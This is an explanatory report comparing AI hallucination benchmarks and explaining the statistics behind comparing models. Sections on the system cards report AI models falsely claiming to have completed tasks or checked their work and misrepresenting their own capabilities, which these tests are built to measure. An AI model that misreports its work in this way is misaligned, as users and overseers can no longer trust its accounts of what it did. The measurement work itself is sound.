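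All these rates depend on one automatic detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from Vectara, acknowledges that current detectors have limitations and presents an alternative called FaithJudge. FaithJudge uses a language model as the grader and gives it examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. It covers answers to questions and text written from data as well as summaries. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

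Even with a perfect detector, a low hallucination rate would not guarantee a good summary. A model could score well by copying a few sentences from the article, even if they missed its main points.

FACTS Grounding is stricter about usefulness. Human writers prepared requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, each with an instruction to answer only from the document. In one, the document describes robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how the robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners. Several grader models judge whether the document supports the whole response. They then mark responses that do not properly address the request, such as vague or evasive ones, as inaccurate even if everything in them is true.

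Cheng and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest score on this part, at 74%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%, although it did better than 2.5 Pro on recall and search. Vectara also ranked Gemini 3 Pro well below a smaller, older Google model. The two tests used different articles, prompts and graders, so their agreement suggests that better recall does not necessarily make a model more faithful to a document.

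The writers avoided requests that required specialist knowledge, calculation or interpretation of the author's intent. This makes the responses easier to grade, but it leaves out much of what professionals do with documents. A lawyer reading a contract, for example, often has to work out how two clauses affect each other.

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which require the model to combine several facts. In one, the model must add the birth years of three boxers, each identified by a different clue. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in score come from how well each model searches and uses the results. Cheng and colleagues removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This made the test more likely to measure search, but a model with better recall may still answer some questions from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 84%, and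 made fewer searches on average than the other top models.

FACTS Multimodal consists of about 1,500 questions on images. To pass, an answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing in the image or the grader's notes. One model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white rather than black. No model scored above 47%.

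The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four parts. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%, and that its error rate was 55% lower than its predecessor's on Search and 35% lower on Parametric. Those gains outweighed its lower score on Grounding. A firm that wants a model to answer from the firm's own documents would learn more from the Grounding score than from the overall score.

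### Conversations with citations

The tests above mostly use one question at a time, whereas HalluHard measures how often a model hallucinates over a conversation in which it must cite its sources. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The legal questions come mainly from an earlier study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions come from famous papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from obscure ones with 5 to 30. The papers date from 2023 or earlier, and the medical guidelines from before 2023, so the models' training data could have included them.

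After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question about something in the conversation. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

To grade an answer, one model picks out individual claims and their citations, and the researchers sample up to five of the claims. For each one, a grader model searches up to five times for the cited source and can read the full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether the citation is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination. The second check catches errors even when the citation is correct. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change.

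Coding answers rarely have citations, so the grader looks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. If it finds one, it counts the whole response as a hallucination. The coding rate is therefore per response, while the other three rates are per claim.

Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (with reasoning) both with and without web search. The table gives the models' hallucination rates, averaged over the three turns.

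| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research papers | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Coding | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by less, so Claude's rate, which was higher without search, became the lower of the two. But Claude's rate on coding and GPT-5.2's rate on law were slightly higher with search.

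With search, both models became good at finding real research papers but still often misreported what was in them. For GPT-5.2, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the share with content that the source did not support fell only from 74% to 52%. Claude's figures fell from 39% to 7% and from 84% to 30%. One reason for the unsupported content is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. The grader could read PDFs, so a model might have to describe a paper from its abstract while the grader checked the description against the full text.

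In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this is because a model's input includes its earlier answers, so it builds on its own mistakes. Consistent with this, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. But the follow-up questions may also be harder than the opening ones, and the test does not separate the two causes.

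In coding, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on. Users tended to start with broad requests, such as asking for a whole program, and then move to narrower ones about one function or bug. A narrower request gives the model fewer opportunities to invent something.

The effect of reasoning depended on the model. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at low, medium and high effort. More effort also produced longer and more detailed answers, with more references that could be wrong.

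In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Obscure works may leave enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess but too little to make it correct. Tests that use only invented items could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

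HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so its high rates do not mean that most of what these models state is false. Without search, the model must also recall the source from memory, which is harder than recalling the fact. A rate of 84% for research papers is a good reason not to trust a model's citations from memory, but it does not measure how often its statements about research are wrong.

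### Producing a finished piece of work

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 tests whether a model can do legal work without inventing facts. Its 120 private tasks cover 24 areas of practice and come from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. The model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to produce files that a law firm might use.

Artificial Analysis has three grader models check each piece of work against a list of criteria. A grader passes the work only if it meets every criterion, and the score for the task is the share of graders that pass it. If two of the three pass it, the score is 67%. Artificial Analysis also checks the work against the task's source documents, and one material hallucination reduces the score to zero.

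A model that satisfies all three graders on 60 of the 120 tasks, and none of them on the rest, scores 50%. If its work on 12 of those 60 tasks contains a material hallucination, such as an invented clause, its score falls to 40%. This scoring makes sense for work that a client may rely on, because one invented clause can make an otherwise excellent contract unusable.

However, the score is not a hallucination rate, because another model could also get 40% by failing 72 tasks on the ordinary criteria and never hallucinating. A hallucination in work that had already failed also doesn't change the score. The result depends, too, on which errors the graders consider material. An incorrect notice period clearly is material, but an incorrect job title might not be.

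Some other tests of professional work have weaker checks. In AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, agents work on business projects with thousands of source files. Part of the marking uses pass-or-fail criteria, and the grader for that part sees the finished work but not the files it cites. The grader is told to judge whether citations are present, specific and well formed. An invented figure with a convincing citation could therefore pass, unless one of the criteria gives the correct figure.

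MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records, is closer to the Harvey test. An answer earns credit only if at least two of three graders find that it is complete and doesn't contradict the record.

### Why the tests rank models differently

The tests differ in what they count and in how they treat a model that declines to answer.

| Test | What the model does | What the main score counts | Abstentions |
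|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts from professional fields | Right answers minus wrong ones | Neutral |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recalls general facts | Right answers | No credit |
| FACTS Parametric | Recalls facts found in Wikipedia | Right answers | No credit |
| FACTS Search | Finds and combines facts from the web | Right answers | No credit |
| FACTS Multimodal | Answers questions about images | Answers with the essential facts and no contradictions | No credit |
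| FACTS Grounding | Answers requests from a document | Responses that the document supports and that address the request | No credit |
| Vectara | Summarizes an article | Summaries that the detector flags | Left out, but shown in the answer rate |
| HalluHard | Answers three linked questions with citations | Claims with a faulty or unsupportive source (in coding, responses with invented code) | Left out of the rate per claim |
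| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Produces legal documents | Work that meets every criterion with no material hallucination | No credit |

These differences can change which model comes first. The next table compares four models from 2025 on three parts of FACTS and on HalluHard without web search. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the table still shows how the order changes between tests. The FACTS figures are accuracy, so higher is better, and the HalluHard figures are hallucination rates, so lower is better.

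| Model | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search | FACTS Grounding | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 73% | 62% | 60% |

(The HalluHard figure for GPT-5 is with reasoning. Without it, the rate was 72%.)

Claude Opus 4.5 finished last by a wide margin on FACTS Parametric because it could not recall most of the facts. When it could look them up, it scored within 11 points of Gemini 3 Pro. Both models were right on about 88% of the search questions they attempted, and most of the gap was due to Opus abstaining on 17% of the questions and Gemini on only 4%. A user who can easily check unanswered questions might see little difference between them.

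Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, comes second on recall and first on documents, but last on search. In FACTS Grounding, the document contains everything the model needs, whereas FACTS Search requires the model to plan a series of searches and combine the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 27% of the search questions it attempted.

On HalluHard, Opus has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models tested, but only by two points. Each FACTS Parametric question requires a specific fact, while HalluHard gives the model some choice over which claims to make in a long answer. A model that knows fewer obscure facts can still do well on HalluHard if it sticks to claims it can support.

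Two closed-book tests can also rank the same models differently. GPT-5 beat Claude 4.1 Opus by 56% to 33% on FACTS Parametric, but by only 39% to 36% on accuracy in AA-Omniscience. On AA-Omniscience's net score, Claude 4.1 Opus came first among the models that Jackson and colleagues tested, while GPT-5 scored below zero. Some of this difference probably comes from the questions, since one test covers topics of general interest and the other covers professional knowledge. The rest comes from the prompt and net score in AA-Omniscience, which favor a model that abstains readily. Even on FACTS Parametric, where abstaining earns nothing, Claude 4.1 Opus abstained on 30% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13%.

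The tests also give different results on whether larger models hallucinate less. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate fell from 85% for GPT-5 nano to 76% for GPT-5 mini and 72% for the full GPT-5 without reasoning. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found no consistent pattern among the models whose sizes are public. A model that knows more can support more of its claims in HalluHard, which lowers its rate. AA-Omniscience's conditional hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so extra knowledge alone does not lower it.

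## Can the hallucination rates that developers publish be compared?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch post, reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same month, Artificial Analysis put Astra's conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at 51%, which is 30% lower than the 72.6% it gave Claude Fable 5.1 on the same test. A buyer who instead compared OpenAI's 4.2% with Fable's 72.6% would conclude that Astra hallucinates about a seventeenth as often.

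### What OpenAI's internal benchmark counts

Different denominators cannot explain most of the gap between 4.2% and 51%. Suppose the 4.2% were a share of all questions, and the questions were like those in AA-Omniscience. A conditional rate of 51% would then require Astra to have answered about 92% of them correctly (1 − 4.2 / 51), compared with 67% for Claude Fable 5.1.

The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than its knowledge of the world. OpenAI lists it among alignment results, next to tests of whether a model gets around restrictions. The post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misrepresent what it can do. That fits the benchmark, since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9. OpenAI doesn't confirm that they are the same test, but the inference is fairly safe.

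A typical error of this kind would be a model with no access to a user's email saying that it has sent a message. This hallucination is serious if the user believes it, but avoiding it requires no knowledge of case law or medicine. A model could describe its own tools perfectly and still invent the dates a user asks for.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, covers two similar tests. One measures how often the model's final messages after coding tasks are misleading, such as by falsely reporting that it has completed an action or checked its work. The other measures how often the model fails to mention that its search tool is unavailable when a task would normally need a search. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was about four times Astra's on the first test and ten times on the second. Neither ratio matches the 2.9 in the launch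 post, so the internal benchmark is probably either a separate test or one of these at another setting.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour. The rates are therefore likely to be higher than users of those products would see. If the internal benchmark works in the same way, even its 4.2% rate does not measure how often Astra misdescribes itself to ChatGPT users.

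### How the figure changed within about a day

OpenAI changed the 4.2% after publishing it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, compares archived copies of the launch post. Five copies from between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. Eastern time on September 3 give 4.2% for Astra. In a copy from 5:20 p.m., Astra's rate is 2% and Sol's has fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the time Fortune published the article the next evening, OpenAI had restored both original figures.

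A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. That explanation is reasonable for a score such as 60%, which means much the same if it moves by two points, but noise of a few points is as large as a rate of 4.2%. The revision also changed how the models compared. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's before the revision and 4.7 times during it.

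Both rates fell, by 2.2 and 2.8 points. Random variation would be as likely to move them in opposite directions as in the same direction, so OpenAI may have changed something that affected both models, such as the grader or the reasoning effort. Sol's score on an internal security test also changed that day, and OpenAI told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Forlini reports no such specific reason for the change in hallucination rates.

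Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that better numbers help its marketing. The return to 4.2% counts against the idea that OpenAI kept its most flattering result. It is harder to answer their other complaint, that the system card gives "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

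Without the number of items in the benchmark, nobody outside OpenAI can judge the revision. With 200 items, 4.2% is about 8 errors and 2% is 4, and two runs could easily differ by that much through chance. With 5,000 items, the figures are 210 and 100, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

### Conversations that users had flagged

The system card also reports a test of factual errors, which is closer to what most people mean by hallucination. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error, and had the newer models respond. It then measured the share of responses that contained any error and the share that repeated the flagged error. If a user had flagged the wrong year for a treaty, a new response that gives the right year but names the wrong signatory would count against the model only on the first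 measure.

Longer answers tend to raise the first measure, as with any rate per response, but length should affect the second much less because it covers only one particular mistake. A model that declined to answer would presumably pass both.

Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least, so comparing them only at maximum effort would understate the improvement for people who use those settings.

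OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use and should not be read as production rates. The way OpenAI chose the conversations may also affect the comparison between models. For example, two models might each make errors in 10% of all conversations, but mostly in different ones. If a tester collects the conversations in which the first model made errors and runs both models on them again, the first might err in half of them and the second in only 15%. The second model would then look more than three times as reliable, although both are equally reliable across all conversations.

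Using conversations from earlier models therefore tends to favour a new model over an old one. How much this affects the comparison with Sol depends on how many of the flagged errors came from Sol or closely related models. Using these conversations would also favour a rival's model over OpenAI's, so a good result on this set would not show that the rival's model hallucinates less in general.

Even so, the second measure is useful because it shows whether OpenAI has fixed the mistakes that its customers noticed, which AA-Omniscience cannot show. It leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may be more harmful.

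### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, except that Fable has stronger safeguards. To measure factual hallucinations, Anthropic ran the public questions from AA-Omniscience, an outside test, on Mythos without search, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score was 0.57, or 57 on the scale that Artificial Analysis uses. This was slightly below the score of the previous version, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

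Artificial Analysis found the same pattern when it compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. But the accuracy and hallucination rate it measured for Fable 5.1 imply a net score of only about 43. Two testers used the same benchmark on essentially the same model and got results 14 points apart.

Several differences could have contributed. Anthropic used only the public questions, although Artificial Analysis later found almost no difference between public and private scores across 86 models. Those questions had been online for seven months by the model's knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so contamination is possible. Fable's safeguards pass some requests to another Claude model, which answered 9% of the questions when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5. If the share was similar for Fable 5.1, these handoffs can hardly explain the whole gap, because most of those answers would have had to change from right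 to wrong to lower the score by 14 points. The prompt, the grader and the reasoning effort may have differed too.

Both testers found that the new version guesses more, but they got different scores. A reader can therefore put some trust in a developer's comparison of its own models on one test. Comparing a score from Anthropic's card with one from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is much riskier, even though both are labeled AA-Omniscience.

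A developer can also choose which measure to put first. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience's net score but 15th on its measure of avoiding hallucination. Anthropic's headline figure for 5.1 is the net score, which by itself barely narrows down the hallucination rate. With no partly correct answers, a net score of 57 could mean 57% right and none wrong, for a conditional rate of zero, or 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, for a conditional rate of 100%. Anthropic also charts the shares of right, wrong and abstaining answers, so readers can work out any of the rates.

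The same card contains a second kind of hallucination measure. In about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, other AI models probed for bad behaviour and scored what they found out of 10. Anthropic defines "input hallucination" as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user. This is a faithfulness error, and Mythos 5.1 made it significantly less than earlier models. The card therefore suggests that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less when reading a file but gives more wrong answers when recalling a fact.

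The audit also scores false claims that a task is complete, which is probably Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's internal benchmark. Mythos 5.1 improved here too. But the score combines how often the behaviour happened with how bad it was, so an average of 1 out of 10 would not mean that the model made false claims 10% of the time. The score therefore can't be converted into a figure comparable with OpenAI's 4.2%.

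Anthropic has changed which tests it reports. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that card used three closed-book tests, including an internal set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of these correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong and gives a conditional rate of 68%. The section on factual hallucinations in the 5.1 card reports only AA-Omniscience, so readers cannot use it to compare the two models on 100Q-Hard.

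Hallucination rates do not capture every kind of unreliability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the next system card about an exercise in which experts used Mythos 5.2 for biological research. Anthropic found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. A grader that checks only whether each cited paper exists and supports the claim could pass such work.

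Google's figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite, where Google also tests rivals' models, so they are easier to compare than results from a private benchmark. But the main scores measure accuracy, not hallucination rates. The 4% hallucination rates for two Gemini 4 models come from Artificial Analysis, and a buyer should compare them only with other rates from the same leaderboard.

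### The case for private tests

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests private. Only OpenAI can build a test from ChatGPT conversations, which contain users' real questions and the mistakes that bothered them enough to report. Publishing these conversations could expose private information even if OpenAI removed users' names.

A private test is also easier to keep out of the training data. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the models might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%. The new tasks may also be harder, and some may be impossible, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Contamination also affects tests of factual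 knowledge, because a question no longer tests what a model does when unsure if the model saw the question and its answer in training.

The drawback is that the same company designs the test, runs it and decides whether to publish the result, so it can leave out a test on which its new model got worse. Even if the questions never enter the training data, the scores can influence which training methods the company keeps, so its models may improve more on its own test than on other tests.

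A developer can describe a private test without revealing the questions. OpenAI says that its new ExploitBench covers 20 flaws across 13 releases of the Chrome browser, and that a limit of 300 turns lowered Sol's score, which was 11.5% when the model reached the limit less often. In the system card, OpenAI reports a simulation of misbehaviour in 54,218 of its own coding tasks, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI could give similar details about the hallucination benchmark without revealing its contents.

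OpenAI could also run its hallucination benchmark on other companies' models. It gives scores for three Claude models on its internal test of safe computer use, but only Astra and Sol have scores on the hallucination benchmark. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra. A similar arrangement could let an outsider check a private hallucination test without publishing it.

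### What a publication must state

A reader needs eight details to judge whether two published rates are comparable.

| Detail | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Test items: their number, and how the tester chose them | Conversations that users flagged for errors give much higher rates than ordinary ones |
| Denominator | Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of 57%, 12% or 13% on AA-Omniscience, depending on the formula |
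| Prompt | An instruction to abstain when unsure can reduce wrong answers |
| Tools | Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate on HalluHard |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2's rate on HalluHard's legal questions was 46% with no reasoning and 26% at high effort |
| Grader | Artificial Analysis has a grade for partly correct answers, while Anthropic reports only right, wrong and abstained |
| Uncertainty | Mythos 5.1's net score was below Mythos 5's, but within the margin of error |
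| Versions of the model and the test | Most net scores fell when Artificial Analysis removed easy questions for v1.1 |

Developers need to specify which effort setting produced a hallucination rate. OpenAI notes under its results that scores are "the maximum at any effort". This means the best result from any setting when a higher score is better, but for a hallucination rate, where lower is better, it could mean either the best result or the worst. The rates for Astra and Sol might also come from different settings.

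The software around the model can affect its score just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, Forlini reports that Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools.

All eight details fit in a few lines. For example, a developer might write that it tested its September version on 2,000 private questions about tax law, at high effort, without tools, and with an instruction to abstain when unsure. The model got 1,300 right and 260 wrong, and abstained on 440. The developer would also name the grader and report how often it agreed with human experts. From the counts, a reader could calculate an overall error rate of 13%, an error rate when answering of 17% and a conditional rate of 37%. If the questions are a random sample of the subject, the margin of error on the overall error rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

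This statement would still not make the result comparable with another developer's rate on medical questions. To compare the models, someone has to run both on the same questions under the same conditions. The details let readers see when nobody has done so.

Developers also need to record changes to the rates they publish. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late revisions are common because the model, its settings and the grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does something similar in the system card, where a dated log records that it corrected Astra's results on a health test after finding a misconfiguration. The corrected card gives Astra 64.7% on the professional version of that test, while the launch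 post gives 63.4%, and readers can find the reason for the difference in the log.

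## When is a difference between two models real?

Even if the same tester runs two models on the same questions under the same conditions, a gap between their hallucination rates may not reflect a real difference. The questions may happen to favor one model, or that model may do worse if the tester runs them again. The grader's mistakes can also widen or narrow the gap.

### The sample of questions

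The questions in a test are a sample of those that the tester could have asked. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions wrong, the standard error of that proportion, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The measured rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. For a rate of 10% on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 4 points either way, from 6% to 14%. The tester would need four times as many questions to halve that margin.

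The formula is unreliable when there are almost no errors. If a model makes no errors on 200 questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true error rate could easily be 1%.

A comparison of two models has two sampling errors, one for each rate. If each model answers its own set of questions, the number of questions needed per model is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

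The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of finding a difference between equal models, and 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Telling a 4% hallucination rate from a 6% rate takes about 1,860 questions per model. With 200 questions per model, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 15%. Telling 4% from 8% takes about 550 questions per model, because the required number falls roughly with the square of the gap.

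The more models a leaderboard compares, the more pairs will differ significantly by chance. Among 18 models there are 153 pairs, and even if all 18 were equally reliable, about 8 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. A buyer who looks for the widest gap is likely to find one of these.

### Asking both models the same questions

Most tests give every model the same questions, and this makes comparisons more precise. Some questions are hard for almost any model, so if one model happens to get many of them, the other does too. Suppose that models A and B answer the same 500 questions, with these results:

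| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 465 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 15 |

A's error rate is 4% and B's is 6%. If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the margin on that 2-point gap is 2.7 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. But the models differ on only 20 questions, and B got 15 of those wrong. If the models were equally reliable, each of the 20 would be as likely to go against A as against B, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4% of the time. This is McNemar's test. Comparing the models question by question also reduces the margin from 2.7 points to 1.7.

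With this much overlap between the models' errors, telling a 4% rate from a 6% rate takes about 780 questions if both models answer the same ones, compared with 1,860 per model if they answer different ones. The saving depends on the overlap. If the errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on only about one question in 500, and using the same questions would not reduce the number each model has to answer.

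To compare two models question by question, a buyer needs the result for each question, but leaderboards often publish only totals. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 at maximum effort and 64 at high effort. With 3,000 questions, the margin on each score is about 2.5 points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the margin on the 3-point difference between them is about 3.5 points, so the totals can't establish that maximum effort is better, though the question-by-question results might.

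### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that each question is independent of the others. But a model's answers to questions about the same document or person are often right or wrong together, so these questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

If the questions come in groups of m, a tester can estimate the effect by dividing their number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

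ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all results within a group are the same. Suppose a tester checks 20 claims in each of 200 biographies, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 4.8, so the 4,000 claims are equivalent to about 830 independent ones. At an error rate of 10%, the margin is 2 points, compared with 0.9 points from the simple formula.

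Clustered standard errors correct for correlation within groups by treating each group as the unit. The clustered bootstrap instead draws whole groups at random many times, with some drawn more than once and others left out, and measures how much the overall rate varies. HalluHard needs such a correction because it takes several claims from each conversation.

### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless score each model on AA-Omniscience from a single run. To justify this, they ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that each model's net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, since a single changed answer would move the score by more than that on the published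 scale of −100 to 100. The standard deviation is therefore below half a point on the published scale, which is small compared with the sampling error.

A model may get 10% of the questions wrong on every run but make different mistakes each time. Two employees who ask it the same question could then get different answers, and a single test run would not reveal this.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures consistency on tasks that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. Four people tried each original prompt without a calculator or web search, and the researchers kept a family only if at least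 three of the four answered correctly.

The researchers gave each prompt to 18 models six times, without tools, and collected 3,264 answers per model. From the six tries, they estimated the chance that a model would answer the prompt correctly four times out of four. If a model made one mistake in six tries, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain no mistake, so the estimate is 33%. For each family, they multiplied the estimates for its four prompts to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right.

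| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | Sixteen tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Each of the 18 models had at least a 98% chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right, so they could do nearly all of these kinds of tasks, but not every time.

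The stricter measure, which fails a whole family for one mistake in 16 tries, can separate models that look similar on one try. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on one try, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points if the two results are treated as separate samples. Over 16 tries, it led by 11.9 points, with a margin of error of 7.7. The stricter rule makes some widening inevitable, but GPT-6.2 Astra also varied less between runs. It was nearly as likely to get a prompt right four times in a row as once.

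On average, about half of the shortfall over 16 tries came from prompts a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts it got wrong only sometimes. Asking a question twice and abstaining if the answers disagree can catch an occasional mistake, but not one the model makes every time.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. Among the 12 most consistent models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts. A test with a single version of each question could therefore catch or miss a weakness by luck. More reasoning helped some models considerably. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort over 16 tries.

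Different models also tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the other three caused few failures. This kind of overlap makes paired comparisons efficient.

These results are not hallucination rates, because about 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image and refusals counted as failures. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for easy requests in general.

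### More runs or more questions?

Repeating a test reduces the noise from individual runs, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always gets 5% of all possible questions wrong, gets another 10% wrong half the time, and always gets the rest right. Its true error rate is 10%. With 200 questions and one run, the margin of error is 4.2 points. Running the same questions ten times reduces it only to 3.6 points, while running 2,000 different questions once, which produces the same number of answers, reduces it to 1.3.

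A tester who treats repeated answers as independent will be overconfident. For GPT-6.2 Astra's score on one try, the simple formula with 3,264 answers gives a margin of 0.5 points. Kelly and colleagues used a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole families, and got a margin of 1.5 points.

Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria, including factuality and consistency, and defined consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

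Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

A daily test can detect problems that six tries on one day would miss, such as a chatbot still giving an old benefit rate after the government changes it. The reason an answer changed is harder to identify, since the company may have updated the model or the chatbot may have found a different web page. The report is also better evidence of how chatbots fail than of which one is most reliable, because ten weeks of daily answers still cover only 22 questions. A model that got all 22 right could have a true error rate above 10% on similar questions.

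### Checking the grader

Testers usually validate a grader by having people mark a random sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. They then calculate the grader's sensitivity, the share of real hallucinations it catches, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound answers it wrongly flags.

Overall agreement with people can be misleading. If 5% of answers contain hallucinations, a grader that never flags anything will agree with a perfect human marker 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

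κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the grader that never flags anything, κ is zero. Perfect agreement gives 1.

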